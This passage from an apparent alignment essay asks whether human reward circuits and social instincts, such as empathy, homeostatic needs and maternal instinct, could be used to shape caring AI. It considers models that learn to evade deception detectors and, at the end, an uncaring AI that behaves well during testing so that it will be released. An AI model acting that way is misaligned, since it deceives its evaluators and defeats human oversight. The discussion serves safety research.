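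The separation is only partial. Byrnes later added that if a system happened upon a form of deception that its detector missed, reward would still make the system repeat it. Rewards also affect what an animal learns by directing its attention, as in Leopold and Averbeck's self-tuition. Someone who looks away from a suffering friend is likewise directing their attention to avoid an unpleasant feeling. One commenter suggested applying the reward only to the parts of a network responsible for desires, but pointed out that a network may not have such parts.

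Other researchers are more willing to try. Goodfire's *Intentional design* compares current AI training to a system that runs without feedback, since developers train a model, test it, adjust the setup and start again. The company wants to steer models while they are learning. *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* distinguishes between studying such methods and using them on the most advanced models. This seems sensible because small experiments could show how quickly models learn to evade a detector. A good experiment would train a model against one detector and keep a second, built by a different method, to check whether the deception had disappeared or only become harder to detect.

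### Minds with stranger concepts

The commenter who suggested that genes could specify concepts by examples was much less hopeful about doing this for AI. He thought the method probably works in people and might work in many current networks, but could fail in a system far more intelligent than a person. Of Turner's three possibilities, he chose the second, though he preferred to say that the human solution doesn't scale.

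His reason was that people's concepts suit their limits. People treat a coin toss as chance, but a system that could calculate the coin's spin and the movement of the air would have less use for that idea. Such a system might also notice regularities that no human has discovered. A set of examples that picks out one concept in a human brain could therefore pick out a different one in the system. Pictures of healthy, smiling people might select "people whose lives are going well" in the human brain and "scenes that humans would approve of" in the system. Both concepts fit every picture, but a staged scene would be as good as a real one only under the second.

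Pope's point about quantum physics is a partial answer, since people's values do survive some changes in their concepts. The commenter replied that people sometimes have a crisis, such as when they start to doubt free will, and then look for a new idea that still fits the cases they feel sure about. This works among humans, who share most of their other concepts, but the result is harder to predict in a mind that shares fewer of them. Language models may stay closer to human concepts because they learn from human writing, but the commenter worried about what happens as systems become more capable.

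*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that an AI's motives need not be especially human-like, as long as they lead to safe behaviour whenever the AI has an opportunity to do something dangerous. Meeting that standard is easier than giving an AI human values, because a machine could refuse to deceive people for reasons no person would recognise. But the paper acknowledges that an AI with long-term goals might look for the nearest harmful plan that its other motives don't rule out.

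### Giving an agent bodily needs

Kulveit's account raises another doubt about the analogy. If human goals rest on old circuits that keep the body warm, fed and unharmed, an AI with no body to look after lacks the needs on which people build their other goals. Training it on human writing would teach it what people want but would not give it those needs.

The patients with spinal injuries and autonomic failure make a strong version of this unlikely. But they kept their hypothalamus and brainstem, so they are evidence only that a mind can do without much of its feedback from the body. An AI starts without both that feedback and the circuits in those brain regions.

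Some researchers have built simple versions of bodily needs into artificial agents. In a framework that Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin published in 2014, an agent's reward is the amount by which an action brings its internal state closer to a target. If an agent's energy should be 10 but is 6, it is 4 units short. A meal that raises its energy to 9 reduces the shortfall to 1, so the reward is 3. The same meal brings no reward to an agent whose energy is already 10, and the reward might be negative if the meal pushes its energy too high. The programmer specifies the need, and the agent learns where to find food and when to look for it.

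In 2024, Naoto Yoshida and Kingson Man used agents of this kind to study helping. Each agent learned by reinforcement to keep its own internal state healthy in three simple simulated environments. In one condition, an agent could observe its partner's internal state. In another, the partner's state directly affected the agent's own. Helpful behaviour appeared only when the agents' states were coupled in this way, and observing the partner's state was not enough to produce it.

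A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose that giving away some food lowers an agent's well-being by 1 unit and spares its partner a loss of 3, and that the agent feels a fraction c of its partner's relief. Giving then changes the agent's well-being by 3c − 1, so it is worthwhile only if c is more than one third. For an agent that merely observes its partner, c is 0 and giving is a loss. The outcome is not very surprising, since an agent that learns only from its own well-being has no reason to help unless it gets something in return.

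The experiment is still useful because it separates understanding another's need from caring about it, and language models clearly have a good deal of that understanding. But the programmers supplied the connection between the two agents. They knew where each agent's internal state was and could pass it to the other as a number. An AI has to infer a person's hunger or grief from words, faces and circumstances. That brings back the problem of connecting a reward to a learned concept, which Yoshida and Man's experiment doesn't solve, although it shows what such a connection could do.

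A harder version of the experiment would hide the partner's state and let each agent learn to infer it from the partner's behaviour. The researchers could then train a predictor on the agent's own distress, as Byrnes proposes, and see whether it also responds to the partner's distress. They should also let agents turn away from each other, because agents might learn to avoid a suffering partner instead of helping, as people sometimes do.

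### Mapping the brain's reward circuits

Marblestone thinks researchers should study how the brain solves these problems before trying to invent everything themselves. He argues in Asterisk that AI researchers have largely mastered two of the three main ingredients of learning, the design of networks and the rules for updating them, but have neglected the third, the training signals. He suggests comparing the steering circuits of related species that have different social instincts, and finding out which simple signals a brain needs to learn something like friendliness. *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, a 2024 roadmap by Patrick Mineault, Marblestone and others, also proposes working out what the brain's learning systems are trained to achieve.

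The work on nest building in deer mice shows that such comparisons can succeed, but a drive to build nests is very different from friendliness. Marblestone expects large brain-mapping projects to take more than a few years to produce results. He also accepts that the work may do little for AI safety if language models can reach general intelligence without becoming more like brains. Even a perfect understanding of human steering, he acknowledges, might not apply to a superintelligence.

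He uses the framework to make sense of a suggestion by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who has become more optimistic about AI because of the maternal instinct. A baby can strongly influence a mother who is far more intelligent and powerful. If researchers knew how the instinct works, they might be able to give an AI a similar attitude to people.

Mouse mothers will approach a loudspeaker playing pup calls, which is a reason to temper this hope. An AI with an equally crude instinct might look after anything that gave the right signals, or change people to make them give more of those signals. Parents also make many decisions for their babies, and most adults would not want an AI to do the same for them. The useful part of the instinct would be the way concern for one individual grows out of those cues, which is the part researchers understand least.

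### How evolution's task differed from a developer's

Evolution had millions of years to adjust inherited rewards, but it favored rewards that led to more descendants, whether or not they made anyone kind. A person who is loyal to friends and cruel to strangers may have as many children as a person who is kind to everybody, and the species survives even though some people care very little about others. From a developer's point of view, evolution's method therefore has a high failure rate, even though it works well enough to pass on genes.

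Developers have some advantages over evolution. They can train many versions of a system quickly, repeat the same test, look inside each version and discard the ones they don't like. They can also leave out spite, which evolution would not have removed if it helped the people who felt it. But developers may have less room for error. Suppose a reward design produces a caring mind 99 times out of 100. In a village of 100 people, 99 neighbours can keep watch on the one exception. If a developer uses that design to train one AI and runs a million copies, there is a 1% chance that all million are uncaring.

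Training 100 versions of an AI and choosing the best would help only if the developer could recognise an uncaring one. A callous person may fail to show concern because they see no reason to pretend. An uncaring AI that understood the test and wanted to be released would have a reason to behave exactly like the other 99.
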